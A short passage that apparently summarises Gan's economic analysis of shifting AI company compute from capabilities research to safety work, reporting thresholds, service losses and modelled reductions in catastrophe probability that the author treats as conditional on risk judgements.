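With Gan's main assumptions, capabilities research is the cheaper source of extra safety compute once it uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. In the accounts Gan cites, the share is 73%, though some of that may not be capabilities research. In one scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% with no change in policy to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan describes these results as conditional on judgements about risk, so they don't measure what extra safety compute would achieve in practice.
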